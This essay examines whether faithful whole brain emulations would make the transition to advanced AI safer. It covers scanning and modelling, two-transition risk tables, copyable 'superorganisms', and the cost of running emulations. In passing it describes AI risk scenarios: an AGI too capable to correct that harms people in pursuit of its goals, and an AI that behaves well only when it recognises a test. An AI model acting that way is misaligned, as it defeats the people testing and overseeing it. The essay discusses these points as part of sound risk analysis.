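# Does promoting whole brain emulation make the world safer?

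## What is whole brain emulation, and how does it differ from AI inspired by the brain?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular person's brain into software. The copy would behave, learn and value things as the person did, and would continue to do so for years. Science fiction usually calls this uploading. Nobody has yet emulated even a worm in this full sense, and in May 2026 the Allen Institute, a medical research organization in Seattle, estimated that human emulation was still a few decades away.

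The founding document of whole brain emulation is Sandberg and Bostrom's technical report *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which followed a workshop of neuroscientists, brain-scanning specialists and computing experts in Oxford in May 2007. Sandberg and Bostrom drew up a roadmap for an idea that had previously appeared mostly in fiction. They listed the technologies an emulation would need, the animals to try first (a worm or an insect, then a mouse, then a larger mammal) and the assumptions that might prove false. They deliberately left out ethics and philosophy. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) adopted the same definition of emulation and assessed how far each technology had come.

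### Matching behavior and matching its causes

In whole brain emulation research, a simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation reproduces, at a chosen level of detail, the internal causes of that behavior.

Sandberg and Bostrom formalize the distinction between simulation and emulation. The brain has state x(t) at time t and receives input I. A rule f updates the state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a second rule g turns the state into behavior, O(t) = g(x(t)). A program has its own state X(t) and its own rules F and G. It simulates the brain if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs to within a tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabeling of the states. A program that gives the right outputs through an ingenious G, but whose F works differently from f, is not an emulation.

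Brains are noisy and very probably chaotic, so no copy could match the original thought for thought, as a strict reading of this definition requires. Sandberg and Bostrom instead require only that the copy's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the copy does is something the person might have done.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) trained on a person's diary. The model would pick up the writer's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none. A diary holds too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. This matters for trust because the situations in which a copy's values would matter most are likely to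 be ones that the original person never wrote about.

Even specialists still use the word "simulation" inconsistently. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), Schons calls language models successful simulations of the brain, but in *Building Brains on a Computer* he says they are not brain simulators because they process information so differently from the brain. Language models are not emulations under either usage.

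### From a preserved brain to running software

Most plans begin with a dead brain. Technicians preserve the tissue's structure chemically, cut the tissue into sections some tens of nanometers thick (a nanometer is a billionth of a meter) and image every section with an electron microscope. The sections must be this thin because the finest axons, the fibers that carry a neuron's signals, can be 50 nanometers across or less. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel until the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another, are visible under a light microscope. Researchers can also use it to label particular proteins, most of which aren't visible under an electron microscope.

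Either way, the brain does not survive. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes two gentler possibilities. In one, tiny devices learn to mimic neurons and replace them one by one. In the other, a scanner records everything from outside the brain. Nobody has a working method for either.

Software then aligns the images, traces each neuron from section to section and marks the synapses, and human proofreaders correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses that join them. A human connectome would contain about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. A 2026 essay, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates that storing it would take about two petabytes, or two million gigabytes, at roughly 100 bits per synapse.

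A connectome computes nothing on its own. It is like a program's stored data. A saved chess game records where every piece stands, but a computer needs both that record and the rules of chess to continue the game. In an emulation, the scan is the equivalent of the saved position. The equivalent of the rules comes from neuron models, which specify how a neuron responds to its inputs, and from rules of plasticity, which specify how synapses and neurons change as the brain learns. The same essay compares the scan to the weights of an artificial neural network, the numbers produced by training, which do nothing until a program uses them.

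In practice the two halves depend on each other. A neuron model is a set of equations with adjustable settings, such as how quickly the neuron recovers after firing or how strong a given synapse is. Schons considers finding the right values for these settings the central difficulty of the field. Researchers can fit some of them to recordings from living animals. In a human brain, they would have to infer most of them from the scan, because nobody can record more than a tiny fraction of the neurons.

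People disagree about whether a scan of neurons' shapes and connections contains enough information for that. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has suggested that the brain has only a few hundred types of neuron, and that a cell's type can be identified from its shape. A participant in the dialogue *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* doubts that such a scan is enough, because learning alters synapses individually, and wants it to also measure the density of many different proteins in the cell membranes. Zanichelli and colleagues list inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem.

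A scan describes one person's brain, but the rules are much the same in everyone. Whoever works them out has therefore learned something about brains in general, even without a scan.

In the final step, a computer runs the emulation. It stores the state of every neuron and synapse and repeatedly updates them all, while a virtual body supplies sights and sounds and carries out movements. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that this does not require understanding how the brain produces intelligence, because thinking should emerge if the parts and their local interactions are right. They concede that modelers need some theory, at least to know which data to collect and how to test the result.

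### How close, and for how long

Fidelity is how closely an emulation matches the brain it copies, and it depends partly on how much detail the emulation includes. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions within molecules. Most people at the 2007 workshop expected emulation to require detail at levels four to six. At level four, the model tracks when each neuron fires and the changing state of its synapses. By level six, it also tracks the concentrations of chemicals inside parts of the cell.

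That expectation rests on what they call scale separation, meaning that a system's large-scale behavior does not depend on the details at smaller scales. Computers have this property, so one can reproduce a computer's logic without tracking its electric currents. Turbulent fluids lack it, and nobody has shown which of the two a brain resembles. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* summarizes the view of the physicist Richard Jones, who thinks that a model would have to go down to the molecules, making the project infeasible. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional tests to guide complex “fidelity” tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, see no fundamental reason why a computer could not include enough biophysical detail to behave like the original. These positions are compatible, since an emulation could be possible in principle and still require a more powerful computer than people will ever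 build.

Fidelity also depends on whose brain the program resembles. On Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of success, a modest emulation shows brain-like activity, such as the slow waves of sleep. A better one has the full range of human behavior and learning but is not any particular person. The next resembles one person's brain more than anyone else's and keeps most of that person's memories and skills, and the one after that could fool the person's friends. The scale ends with two questions, whether the emulation is conscious and whether it is the same person or only a copy. Chalmers treats these questions separately, and no behavioral test settles either. Someone deciding whether to be uploaded needs answers to both, but everybody else's safety depends first on how the emulation acts.

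The hardest part of whole brain emulation may be modeling how the brain changes over time. If the scan were perfect and the neuron models were good, but the synapses stayed exactly as scanned, the copy might act like the person for seconds or minutes, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. It could not learn, form new memories, or get to know the person talking to it. A language model can do useful work with fixed weights because its makers trained it beforehand, but a brain has no separate training phase and learns as it is used.

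The missing changes happen at different speeds. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, and biophysicists have tested the equations for this over decades. Synapses strengthen or weaken briefly over a second or so, and more durably over minutes to hours. Over days and weeks, neurons grow new connections and prune old ones. The slower the process, the more complicated its molecular machinery and the less well neuroscientists understand it. Slower processes are also hard to observe, because the methods that resolve a synapse in full detail destroy the tissue, so nobody can image the same synapse again a week later. When Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models, they therefore ask whether a model can learn over seconds, over days or over years. Schons includes the full growth and pruning of connections among the minimum requirements for a faithful emulation.

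Slightly wrong plasticity rules could cause less obvious harm than frozen synapses. The 2026 essay predicts that an emulation with such rules would remain coherent but drift, much as long-term drug use can change how a person learns, feels and behaves. The evidence is indirect, since there is no emulation to test. Antidepressants, lost sleep and even a small genetic difference measurably affect mood or thinking, while patients who have lost a good deal of brain tissue can often still think and speak. If the prediction is right, the drift would be a serious problem for anyone who wanted the emulation to keep the original person's values, and a short test would not reveal it.

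### Three routes to machine intelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compares three ways of building AGI, including whole brain emulation. If a laboratory scanned the brain of a mathematician who had just died and emulated it, the resulting program would remember her students, share her scruples and approach problems the way she would have.

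Brain-inspired AI, which the older literature calls neuromorphic AI, borrows principles or parts from the brain without copying any particular person's brain. For example, engineers might discover how the brain stores an event after a single exposure and build that mechanism into an otherwise artificial system. The system would learn quickly, but it would have no memories of a childhood or friends, and the borrowed mechanism would not make it care about people.

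De novo AI is built without drawing on how the brain works, beyond at most a loose early analogy. Today's language models, for example, start from random numbers, which a training program adjusts until the model predicts text well. Schons compares these models to airplanes, which fly with engines and metal frames instead of a bird's feathers and muscles.

Eth places a model of a generic human brain, rather than a particular person's, somewhere between brain-inspired AI and emulation. He also notes that brain-inspired AI requires more conceptual understanding of the brain, while emulation requires more detailed knowledge of it. Both draw on neuroscience and computing power.

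### Why the order of arrival matters

People who worry about AGI mostly worry about its goals. A machine pursues whatever its design and training have led it to pursue, and nobody knows how to write down fairness or happiness in a form that a machine would reliably follow. If its goals differ from ours and it is less capable than we are, people can correct it or switch it off. If it is far more capable, and perhaps able to improve its own code, they may be unable to. It could then harm people without hating them, because they stood in the way of its goals. Researchers call the task of preventing this "alignment". In 2014 the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged his field to build intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". Emulation is relevant because an emulation might inherit human values from the brain it copies.

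If some kinds of advanced technology are safer than others, it may help to develop the safer ones first. Bostrom named this strategy differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) quotes the original definition: "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Bostrom reasoned that people evade bans on profitable technologies, whereas governments and funders can often influence which of two inventions comes first. He wanted vaccines and diagnostics to be developed before biological weapons. The working paper *Differential technology development* cites low-emission technologies as an area where this kind of preference is already applied.

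Nielsen thinks the idea is harder to apply than it sounds, because informed people disagree about which technologies are protective. Even a missile shield might make its owner feel safe enough to strike first. In his own 2002 paper, Bostrom counted superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth hastening, because he thought it would help with other dangers such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now agree. Bostrom made one possible exception in the same passage. If it is important to reach superintelligence through uploading and not through AI, then it might be useful to develop nanotechnology first, because it would make uploading easier.

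Emulation is a difficult case for the strategy because the finished product may make the world safer while the research behind it makes the world more dangerous. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a true emulation would be very helpful but opposes the work because partial progress might speed up other AI. Would the world be safer if faithful emulations arrived before other kinds of AGI? And does working on them make that order more likely, or does it mainly speed up the AI that people fear?

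## How much safer would the world be if faithful emulations simply arrived?

Suppose faithful emulations of human beings arrived tomorrow without anyone having to do dangerous research. Most people who have studied the question think this would make the world safer. Anna Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (2011) reports an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, in which the vast majority expected emulation to allow a safer route to AGI. The participants were not a random sample, but they had real reasons. Those reasons look weaker once one considers what the emulations would do next and how much they would cost to run.

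### What an emulation would bring with it

The simplest argument is that emulations would inherit human values. The announcement of the Foresight Institute's *Neurotech Workshop 2023* (2023) calls emulations "aligned software intelligence" and expresses hope that their presence would reduce the risk from unaligned AGI.

Salamon is more guarded in a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*. She says that emulations have our values and care about our survival, "maybe", while showing a picture of marching soldiers. Bostrom has the same reservation. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on his book *Superintelligence*, he doubts that human nature is a good template, since people are often not very nice. A faithful copy of a cruel person would also be cruel, so inheriting human values helps only if somebody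 chooses well whom to copy. Whoever pays for the computers will probably make that choice.

Emulations would also be familiar. People have long experience of how other people respond to money, fatigue, flattery and fear. Salamon points out that people could use this knowledge before the first emulation runs, to choose candidates and design institutions that reward good behavior. Nobody can prepare in that way for an AI whose design does not exist yet. Bostrom objects that the familiarity ends as soon as someone modifies the emulation, and that an AI, unlike the brain, can be designed to be easy to understand.

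Operators could also test an emulation in ways that no employer could test a living person. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) describes saving an emulation's state, starting a copy from it, and putting the copy in a staged situation to observe both its behavior and the running software. The operators could then repeat the process from the same saved state with a different situation. They could offer the same person a bribe in a thousand different ways without her learning from earlier attempts. They would then know a good deal about that saved state and could staff a sensitive post with fresh copies of it.

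If emulations are people, a decent society might forbid tempting thousands of copies and then deleting them. Salamon accepts that moral objections could rule such methods out. The safety case would then have to rest on the character of the people copied and on ordinary supervision.

### Turning four years into four thousand

Salamon's most striking argument is about time. In a race to build AGI, each competitor has a reason to neglect safety for speed. A competitor with a long lead can afford to be careful, and emulations might make a lead much longer. She takes her example from the atomic bomb, where the United States was four years ahead of the next country. Suppose that the leader in an AI race has the same lead and gets emulations first, along with enough hardware to run them at a thousand times human speed. In each calendar year an emulated researcher would then experience a thousand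 years:

4 calendar years × 1,000 = 4,000 subjective years

At a hundredfold speed-up, the figure would be 400 years. The leader could spend all that time on safety measures before the rival caught up.

The speed-up would also change the kind of research that gets done. Salamon cites a joke by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, "Moore's Law of Mad Science", by which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. The joke depends on computers getting faster while their users don't. Emulations would speed up along with the computers, so to them the computers would never seem to improve. At a thousandfold speed-up, an hour-long calculation would seem to take six weeks. Emulated researchers would have plenty of time to think but very little computing power per thought, so Salamon expects them to rely on theoretical understanding where human researchers would use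 brute force. Because emulations could run fast and in many copies, they could also closely monitor the less humanlike AI systems that came later.

The multiplication is right, but it assumes the rival has no emulations for four years. If the rival steals a scan or builds its own in the second year, both sides then work at the faster speed and the lead stops growing. The same problem arises between careful and careless researchers. In the discussion thread *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, one commenter objects that emulation would give extra time to dangerous AI projects as well as safe ones, unless safety researchers came to dominate the technology. Another replies that this would still be a better race than the present one. Safe AI is harder to build than careless AI, so its builders would need a large advantage to finish first today, whereas a small lead in emulation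 might be enough. The second commenter adds that a group that dominated emulation would have little reason to hurry on to AGI. The first agrees that it would have no strong reason to, but says it might do so out of stupidity.

Running emulations faster would not speed up their experiments. To a researcher running a thousand times faster than a human, a month spent training an AI system would feel like 83 years. In four years, the leader would get 4,000 years of thought but only four years of data. That may be plenty for mathematics but much less adequate for work that depends on seeing how large AI systems behave.

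No one has lived for 4,000 years, so nobody knows whether a person's values would survive that long. Resetting an emulation to a saved state would restore its values but erase whatever it had learned since. A research program could get around this by having each copy write up its results for the next, as human generations do, but human values have changed over 4,000 years of passing on knowledge this way.

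### The second transition

Emulations would not end AI research. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it sooner, so Salamon describes a world with emulations as an unstable state that leads either to AGI or to a lasting halt in research. She says the same of the present. In her account, the stable outcomes are human extinction, totalitarianism, and an explosion of machine intelligence, whether or not people control it. She thinks the odds are "probably better" starting from a world with emulations than from the present.

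Bostrom is less sure, because a world that gets emulations first has to survive both their arrival and the later arrival of more capable AI. Even if each transition is safer than going straight to AI, the two together may not be. Suppose going straight to AI carries a 30 percent risk of permanent catastrophe and the arrival of emulations carries a 10 percent risk.

| Route | Risk from emulations | Risk from later AI | Total risk |
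|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to AI | none | 30% | 30% |
| Emulations first, and they don't help with AI | 10% | 30% | 37% |
| Emulations first, and they halve the risk from AI | 10% | 15% | 23.5% |

The totals are slightly lower than the sums because a world that fails at the first step cannot fail again at the second. In the second row, the chance of getting through both steps is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which leaves a 37 percent risk. With these numbers, emulations make the world safer only if they reduce the risk from later AI to below about 22 percent.

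In general, if *d* is the risk of going straight to AI, *e* the risk from emulations and *s* the risk from AI afterwards, then the route through emulations is safer when (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*) is greater than 1 − *d*. So if emulations are as dangerous as going straight to AI, no reduction in the later risk can make the emulation route safer. People who are more pessimistic about AI also have more reason to want emulations. A commenter in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress* quotes a 2011 workshop report as putting humanity's chance of a good outcome at roughly 14 percent if de novo AI comes first. On that estimate, with the same 10 percent risk from emulations, the chance of success at the second step would only have to rise from 14 to about 16 percent. This fits Bostrom's view that emulation looks better to people who doubt that unaided humans can work out how to control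 AI.

*Superintelligence 27* summarizes several reasons Bostrom gives why a world of emulations might handle the second step better. The arrival of AI should be less explosive in a world whose inhabitants were already numerous and fast. An AI is probably easier to control when its overseers are closer to it in ability. If the emulations were also cleverer than ordinary people, they would presumably make fewer mistakes. And the group that led in emulation technology might be far enough ahead to develop AI without much interference. Most of these reasons require emulations to be fast, cheap, or smarter than the people they came from, not just to exist.

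The first transition might also be more gradual than a direct jump to AI, since emulations would be faster and more numerous people rather than a new kind of mind. That could leave more time to respond. Bostrom isn't convinced that it would be slower, and he thinks a slow transition is more likely to produce several rival powers, which he considers a danger in itself. He concludes that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on the combined risk of both transitions is unclear.

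### Copies that work, vote and fight together

The 10 percent risk in the table is made up. Estimating the real risk requires asking what a society with copyable people would be like, a question Shulman and the economist Robin Hanson have thought about more than most people.

Shulman starts from Hanson's economics. If a skilled emulation can earn more than its computer costs to rent, someone will rent another computer and make another copy. This continues until wages fall to the cost of computing, which may be far less than a human needs to live on. People who own capital could still do well. *Superintelligence 18*, from the same reading group, predicts that biological humans will prosper if they have some investments, don't lose too much of their property to theft or clever maneuvers, and don't multiply too quickly. Emulations that live on wages would have no capital to fall back on. At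 subsistence level, a slightly more productive group of copies could outbid the others for computers, and the others could no longer afford to run.

Shulman argues that a group of emulations is more productive if its members are willing to be deleted. A firm could save an employee's state when she is rested and alert, start a copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy when the job is done. He thinks this could multiply output severalfold. An employee who cared about her own survival would try to escape, while one who identified with all her copies would regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Competition would therefore favor employees who identify with their copies. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations who will each sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

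Such a group could be frightening in war and in government. Shulman imagines two countries, each able to destroy the other completely with a first strike, although retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. A 90 percent chance of death would deter ordinary people, but a superorganism that could restore its members from saved copies would regard the loss as a temporary shortage of hardware. Inside a country, a government could fill its army, police and civil service with copies of one loyal mind and replace each copy before its opinions drifted. It could also assign a copy to watch each resident. Shulman notes that this could enforce a liberal constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

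Shulman also sees how superorganisms could make the world safer. Two hostile states could police an arms treaty with inspection teams made up of copies from both sides. If the teams were regularly reset to a saved state, they could inspect everything without carrying secrets home. Such arrangements might, on a larger scale, produce a single authority able to prevent dangerous competition everywhere. Shulman therefore thinks superorganisms increase the risk of a world government with bad values but reduce the risk that no one is in charge. He suggests carefully selecting and testing the first emulations to shape their character.

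Hanson disagrees with much of this. In *Shulman On Superorgs* he observes that strong loyalty and shared values are common in teams and firms but much weaker in nations or across the species, and he sees no reason for emulations to differ. Copies assigned to different jobs would learn different things, which may be hard to merge into one mind. A group that kept going back to a single version of a person would innovate less, and that version might be worse than a specialist at every task. Hanson also thinks that property, contracts and trade would secure most of the gains that Shulman attributes to self-sacrifice. For example, an emulation could agree before being copied that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer cover its expenses. He concludes that organizations of emulations might be somewhat larger than ours, but he sees no reason to expect them to cover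 a whole civilization.

Hanson is persuasive about the economy as a whole, but his argument is less reassuring about concentrated power. A dictator would need only a loyal police force, not a superorganism the size of a civilization, and a guard's work probably suffers less from a lack of innovation than an engineer's. Hanson expects that all the workers in some range of tasks may be copies of one intensely trained emulation. The danger may not even require an organization. At a 2019 workshop, the neuroscientist Randal Koene raised the possibility that a single malicious person, once uploaded, could come to dominate everyone else (Wiley 2019, *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*).

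### Edited and stolen minds

A faithful emulation may not stay faithful, since its owner, its employer or the emulation itself could change it. Salamon compares the brain to badly organized computer code, which is hard to improve deliberately. But evolution improved it through blind variation, and experimenters could do the same much faster by altering copies and keeping those that performed best. She warns that edited brains could "become inhuman fast". Shulman expects most alterations to cause impairment or mental illness and a few to raise productivity. He argues that when falling behind means failure, competitors will adopt even changes that risk insanity or a shift in values. After enough rounds of such changes, the population might have lost happiness, humor and all other traits that didn't make money.

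The advantage of emulations is that they have human minds, but keeping pace with AI would mean altering those minds. At the 2019 workshop Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, suggested that there might be an "uncanny valley" of very capable emulations that aren't quite human. He also doubted that emulations could keep up, just as little could have been done to make horses competitive with cars. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* adds that making someone much more intelligent is a far larger intervention than any drug, and that its effects might be harder to interpret than those of changing an AI whose architecture engineers control.

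Outsiders could do the damage too. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain*, reporting on a talk by Sandberg, lists illegal copying, instant erasure and editing among the risks to an emulation. A thief would have the person's skills and knowledge, and could experiment on the copy in private until it cooperated. A copy of the most trusted person in a government would be especially useful to a thief.

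*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) argues that the risk from emulation depends largely on whether defenders can keep intruders out of their computers. If they can, emulation looks comparatively safe. If computing power is easy to steal, thieves can use it to run more copies, and emulation is more likely to destabilize relations between states. Sharing the technology openly should make it safer if computers are secure, because no single group would have it to itself, but may add to the danger if they are not. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively expect security to be achievable and therefore favor openness.

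### The price of an hour of thought

Most of these hopes and fears assume that emulations will be cheap and fast. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates, however, that with current hardware, one emulation running at human speed would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a chip Nvidia makes for AI data centers. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, it would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run.

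Most of the chips are needed for their memory. A program can avoid much of the calculation by updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it, because most neurons fire just a few times a second. But it must still keep the state of every synapse in memory, including the variables that govern learning. That takes three to five petabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes. Dropping the weakest synapses would reduce the number of chips, though nobody has shown that a detailed brain model would still work properly afterwards.

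The model also can't run much faster than five times human speed. It advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and all the chips must finish one step before any can begin the next. At five times human speed, they have 20 microseconds for each step. With 20,000 chips, calculating the neurons' activity takes about 11 microseconds, which leaves some time for communication. At ten times human speed, each step would have to fit into 10 microseconds, which is too short for the neurons alone. At Salamon's thousandfold speed, a step would last a tenth of a microsecond, and a single message between chips takes around ten times that long. The largest existing simulation, a 2024 model of 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips, ran about 120 times slower than a brain.

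At five times human speed, Salamon's example becomes:

4 calendar years × 5 = 20 subjective years

Running one emulation for those four years would cost about $1.4 billion at the essay's central price of $40,000 an hour. The essay estimates that one percent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run 20 emulations, which together would supply 400 years of a researcher's life for $28 billion. A hundred living researchers would supply the same 400 years over the same period for $160 million, assuming a 2,000-hour working year and the essay's figure of $200 an hour for a senior professional.

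The leader would still gain an advantage it couldn't get by hiring more people, because one mind could spend 20 years following a difficult line of thought while the rival's researchers had four. Some problems may require that. But according to the essay, the 20,000 chips that run one emulation could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

These figures describe a detailed biological model on today's chips, so later emulations could be cheaper. The essay cites a 2020 estimate by Joe Carlsmith that a computer might match the brain's abilities with roughly a thousandth of the calculation. One approach would be distillation, which here means training a smaller network to imitate the emulation. According to the essay, distillation could probably reproduce a few seconds of someone's behavior at reasonable cost, but it is much less clear that it could reproduce how a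 person's beliefs and memories develop over months or years. A cheap copy that was faithful only for seconds would be a poor substitute. Better chips would help, but they would help other kinds of AI too.

High costs make the dangers smaller too. All the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations, which is too few for Shulman's armies and police forces. Copies that cost $40,000 an hour wouldn't drive anyone's wages down to subsistence either. Eckersley and Sandberg similarly think that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because processors would be slower and its impact more gradual. Emulations cheap and fast enough to transform AI safety research could also transform war and politics, but at the essay's prices they would do little to change any of these.

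### A trusted person or a tested machine

A few expensive emulations might still be worth having in positions where trust matters more than output. The 2026 essay gives reasons to doubt even this. Some concern inaccurate copies, which we are assuming away here, but others apply even to perfect copies. By the time emulations exist, developers will have put far more effort into designing, aligning and testing AI systems than emulations, and will be able to see much more of what goes on inside the AI systems. An emulation would also face circumstances that no human has faced. It might know that its body was dead, that other copies of it were running, and that someone could pause or delete it at any time, so even an excellent record as a living person would be limited evidence of how it would behave.

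Shulman's repeated tests partly answer this objection, because the operators could put copies into exactly those circumstances before trusting any of them. They could also record the activity of every simulated neuron, so an emulation's workings would be no more hidden than an AI's. They would still have to interpret the recordings, and the essay is probably right that AI would have a long head start in interpretation.

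The comparison also assumes that AI alignment will have succeeded, or at least that tests will reveal if it has not. Nobody would need emulations for safety in that case, so they would matter most if the assumption were false, for instance if an AI had learned to behave well only when it recognized a test. A person's concern for others comes from a different source and existed before anyone tested for it, so an emulation might catch an error that every AI trained in a similar way would miss.

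Living people have that advantage too. The essay argues that they can oversee AI with the help of AI tools, at far lower cost and without anyone dying for a scan. An emulation would be the better overseer only if the work were too fast for a living person but slow enough for a mind running at five times human speed.

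## If a faithful emulation would be welcome, why not work toward one?

A foundation whose trustees believe that faithful emulations would make the world safer could still be wrong to spend $100 million on emulation research. Whether to push for emulation depends on everything the push would change, not just on whether it would be good to have a working emulation. That includes changes that come years before any emulation runs, or that come even if none ever does.

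Long before anyone could copy a person, the foundation's grantees would have built better microscopes, mapped animal brains, and published neuron models and rules of plasticity, all of which people building other kinds of AI could use. The grants would also create a group of scientists and companies with an interest in seeking more funding, which Bostrom lists as one way investment could speed up emulation. But he also points out that if the money only moved scientists from ordinary neuroscience to emulation, neuroscience as a whole might not advance any faster.

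*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* opposes the research despite a very favorable view of a faithful emulation. It grants that an uploaded person would be dangerously powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity, but still treats a true emulation as a more or less aligned AGI that might have "a solid shot at ending the acute risk of unaligned AGI".

In her talk, Salamon also separates whether emulation would be safer from whether anyone can make it come first. She thinks it would probably be safer, and is most uncertain about the second question. Emulation needs computer hardware, brain imaging, and enough computational neuroscience to interpret the images. Hardware is hard to influence from outside the industry. Engineers can automate imaging, and some already have. Computational neuroscience is therefore the most likely bottleneck, and extra funding could speed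 it up. But progress in any of the three would also speed up brain-like AI, so whether a push helps depends on which of the two it would speed up more, and by how much.

### Putting numbers on a push

Salamon's question has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that one of three kinds of machine intelligence arrives first: emulation (E), brain-inspired AI (N) or de novo AI (D). Let pE, pN and pD be their chances of coming first, which add up to 1, and let sE, sN and sD be the chances of a good future in each case. The overall chance of a good future is then

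pE × sE + pN × sN + pD × sD

Now suppose a push raises the chance of E by dE and the chance of N by dN, both at the expense of D. The change in safety is

dE × (sE − sD) + dN × (sN − sD) − c

where c is the cost of machine intelligence of any kind arriving sooner, with less time to prepare. The first term is the benefit the trustees had in mind. The second is the side effect, which is harmful if brain-inspired AI is more dangerous than de novo AI.

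The quantity sE has to cover everything that happens after emulations arrive, including the second transition to more capable AI. E includes only emulations faithful enough to keep a person's values and judgment. Bostrom suggests drawing the line between emulation and brain-inspired AI in about the same place, because those are the properties that would matter for control. A distorted copy that works well but has lost the person's scruples belongs under N.

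For an example, leave timing aside and take sE = 0.5, sD = 0.3 and sN = 0.2. These values, like the others below, are invented. Suppose the push adds one percentage point to the chance of emulation coming first and three points to the chance of brain-inspired AI:

1 × (0.5 − 0.3) + 3 × (0.2 − 0.3) = 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1

The push lowers the chance of a good future by a tenth of a percentage point, even though emulation is by far the safest of the three. It would break even if it added two points of N for each point of E. In general, the break-even ratio of N to E is (sE − sD) / (sD − sN), which is emulation's advantage divided by brain-inspired AI's disadvantage, both relative to de novo AI.

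| Assumption | sE | sD | sN | Break-even, points of N per point of E | Effect of +1 E and +3 N, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2 | −0.10 |
| Emulation is very safe | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 6 | +0.30 |
| Emulation is only slightly safer than de novo AI | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Brain-inspired AI is much worse | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1 | −0.40 |
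| Brain-inspired AI is nearly as safe as de novo AI | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 10 | +0.14 |
| Brain-inspired AI is safer than de novo AI | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 | none | +0.35 |

In the last row the side effect is welcome too, so the push helps at any ratio. Whether that row is realistic depends on how safe brain-inspired AI would be compared with what engineers would otherwise build. Bostrom expects brain-inspired AI to be less safe on average, though he allows that some de novo designs would be worse than some brain-inspired ones. His reason is that engineers who copy parts of the brain may build a working machine without understanding why it works. An emulation has the same problem, but it would at least have human motives, which brain-inspired AI would not have by default.

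This argument is weaker now than when Bostrom made it in 2014. He assumed that anyone building a mind from the ground up would usually need to understand it fairly well. But developers train today's language models instead of designing them part by part, and can explain only some of what goes on inside. Since de novo AI is now only partly understood too, sN is closer to sD, but that doesn't show that sN is higher. sN would be higher only if the borrowed parts made a machine's goals more human or its workings easier to check, and a mechanism for fast learning, say, would do neither.

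The risks of the second transition can also make the first term negative. In the earlier example, the chance of avoiding catastrophe was 70 percent going straight to AI. Going through emulations, it was 76.5 percent if they helped with the later AI and 63 percent if they didn't. At 63 percent, every point of E reduces safety even before counting side effects, and at 76.5 percent, each point adds only 0.065 points of safety. In that case, if brain-inspired AI is ten points worse than de novo AI, as in the starting example, promoting emulation does harm once it adds more than 0.65 points of N per point of E.

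A push for emulation could even make emulation less likely to come first. If AI developers picked up the neuroscience quickly, brain-inspired AI might arrive before an emulation that would otherwise have come first. In that case dE is negative. If E fell by one point and N rose by four, the loss would be 0.6 points at the starting values.

The remaining term is c. Suppose an extra year of preparation adds one percentage point to the chance of a good future, whichever technology comes first. A push that raises E by one point and leaves N unchanged gains 0.2 points, but bringing machine intelligence forward by about ten weeks would cancel that gain. So even a modest value for time can outweigh the other terms, as it did when a group worked through the question in 2011.

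### From a wish to a recommendation

Salamon reports a 2009 poll in which the vast majority of workshop participants expected emulation to provide a safer route to AGI. One attendee recalled that almost everyone hoped for uploads before AGI, and that the only people who didn't were building AGI themselves without working on its safety. Someone who wrote about the workshop a year later had the impression that this hope came mainly from fear of a sudden jump in AI ability, and much less from enthusiasm for emulation. The poll was about whether having emulation would help, and neither it nor these recollections show how many participants would have funded research toward it.

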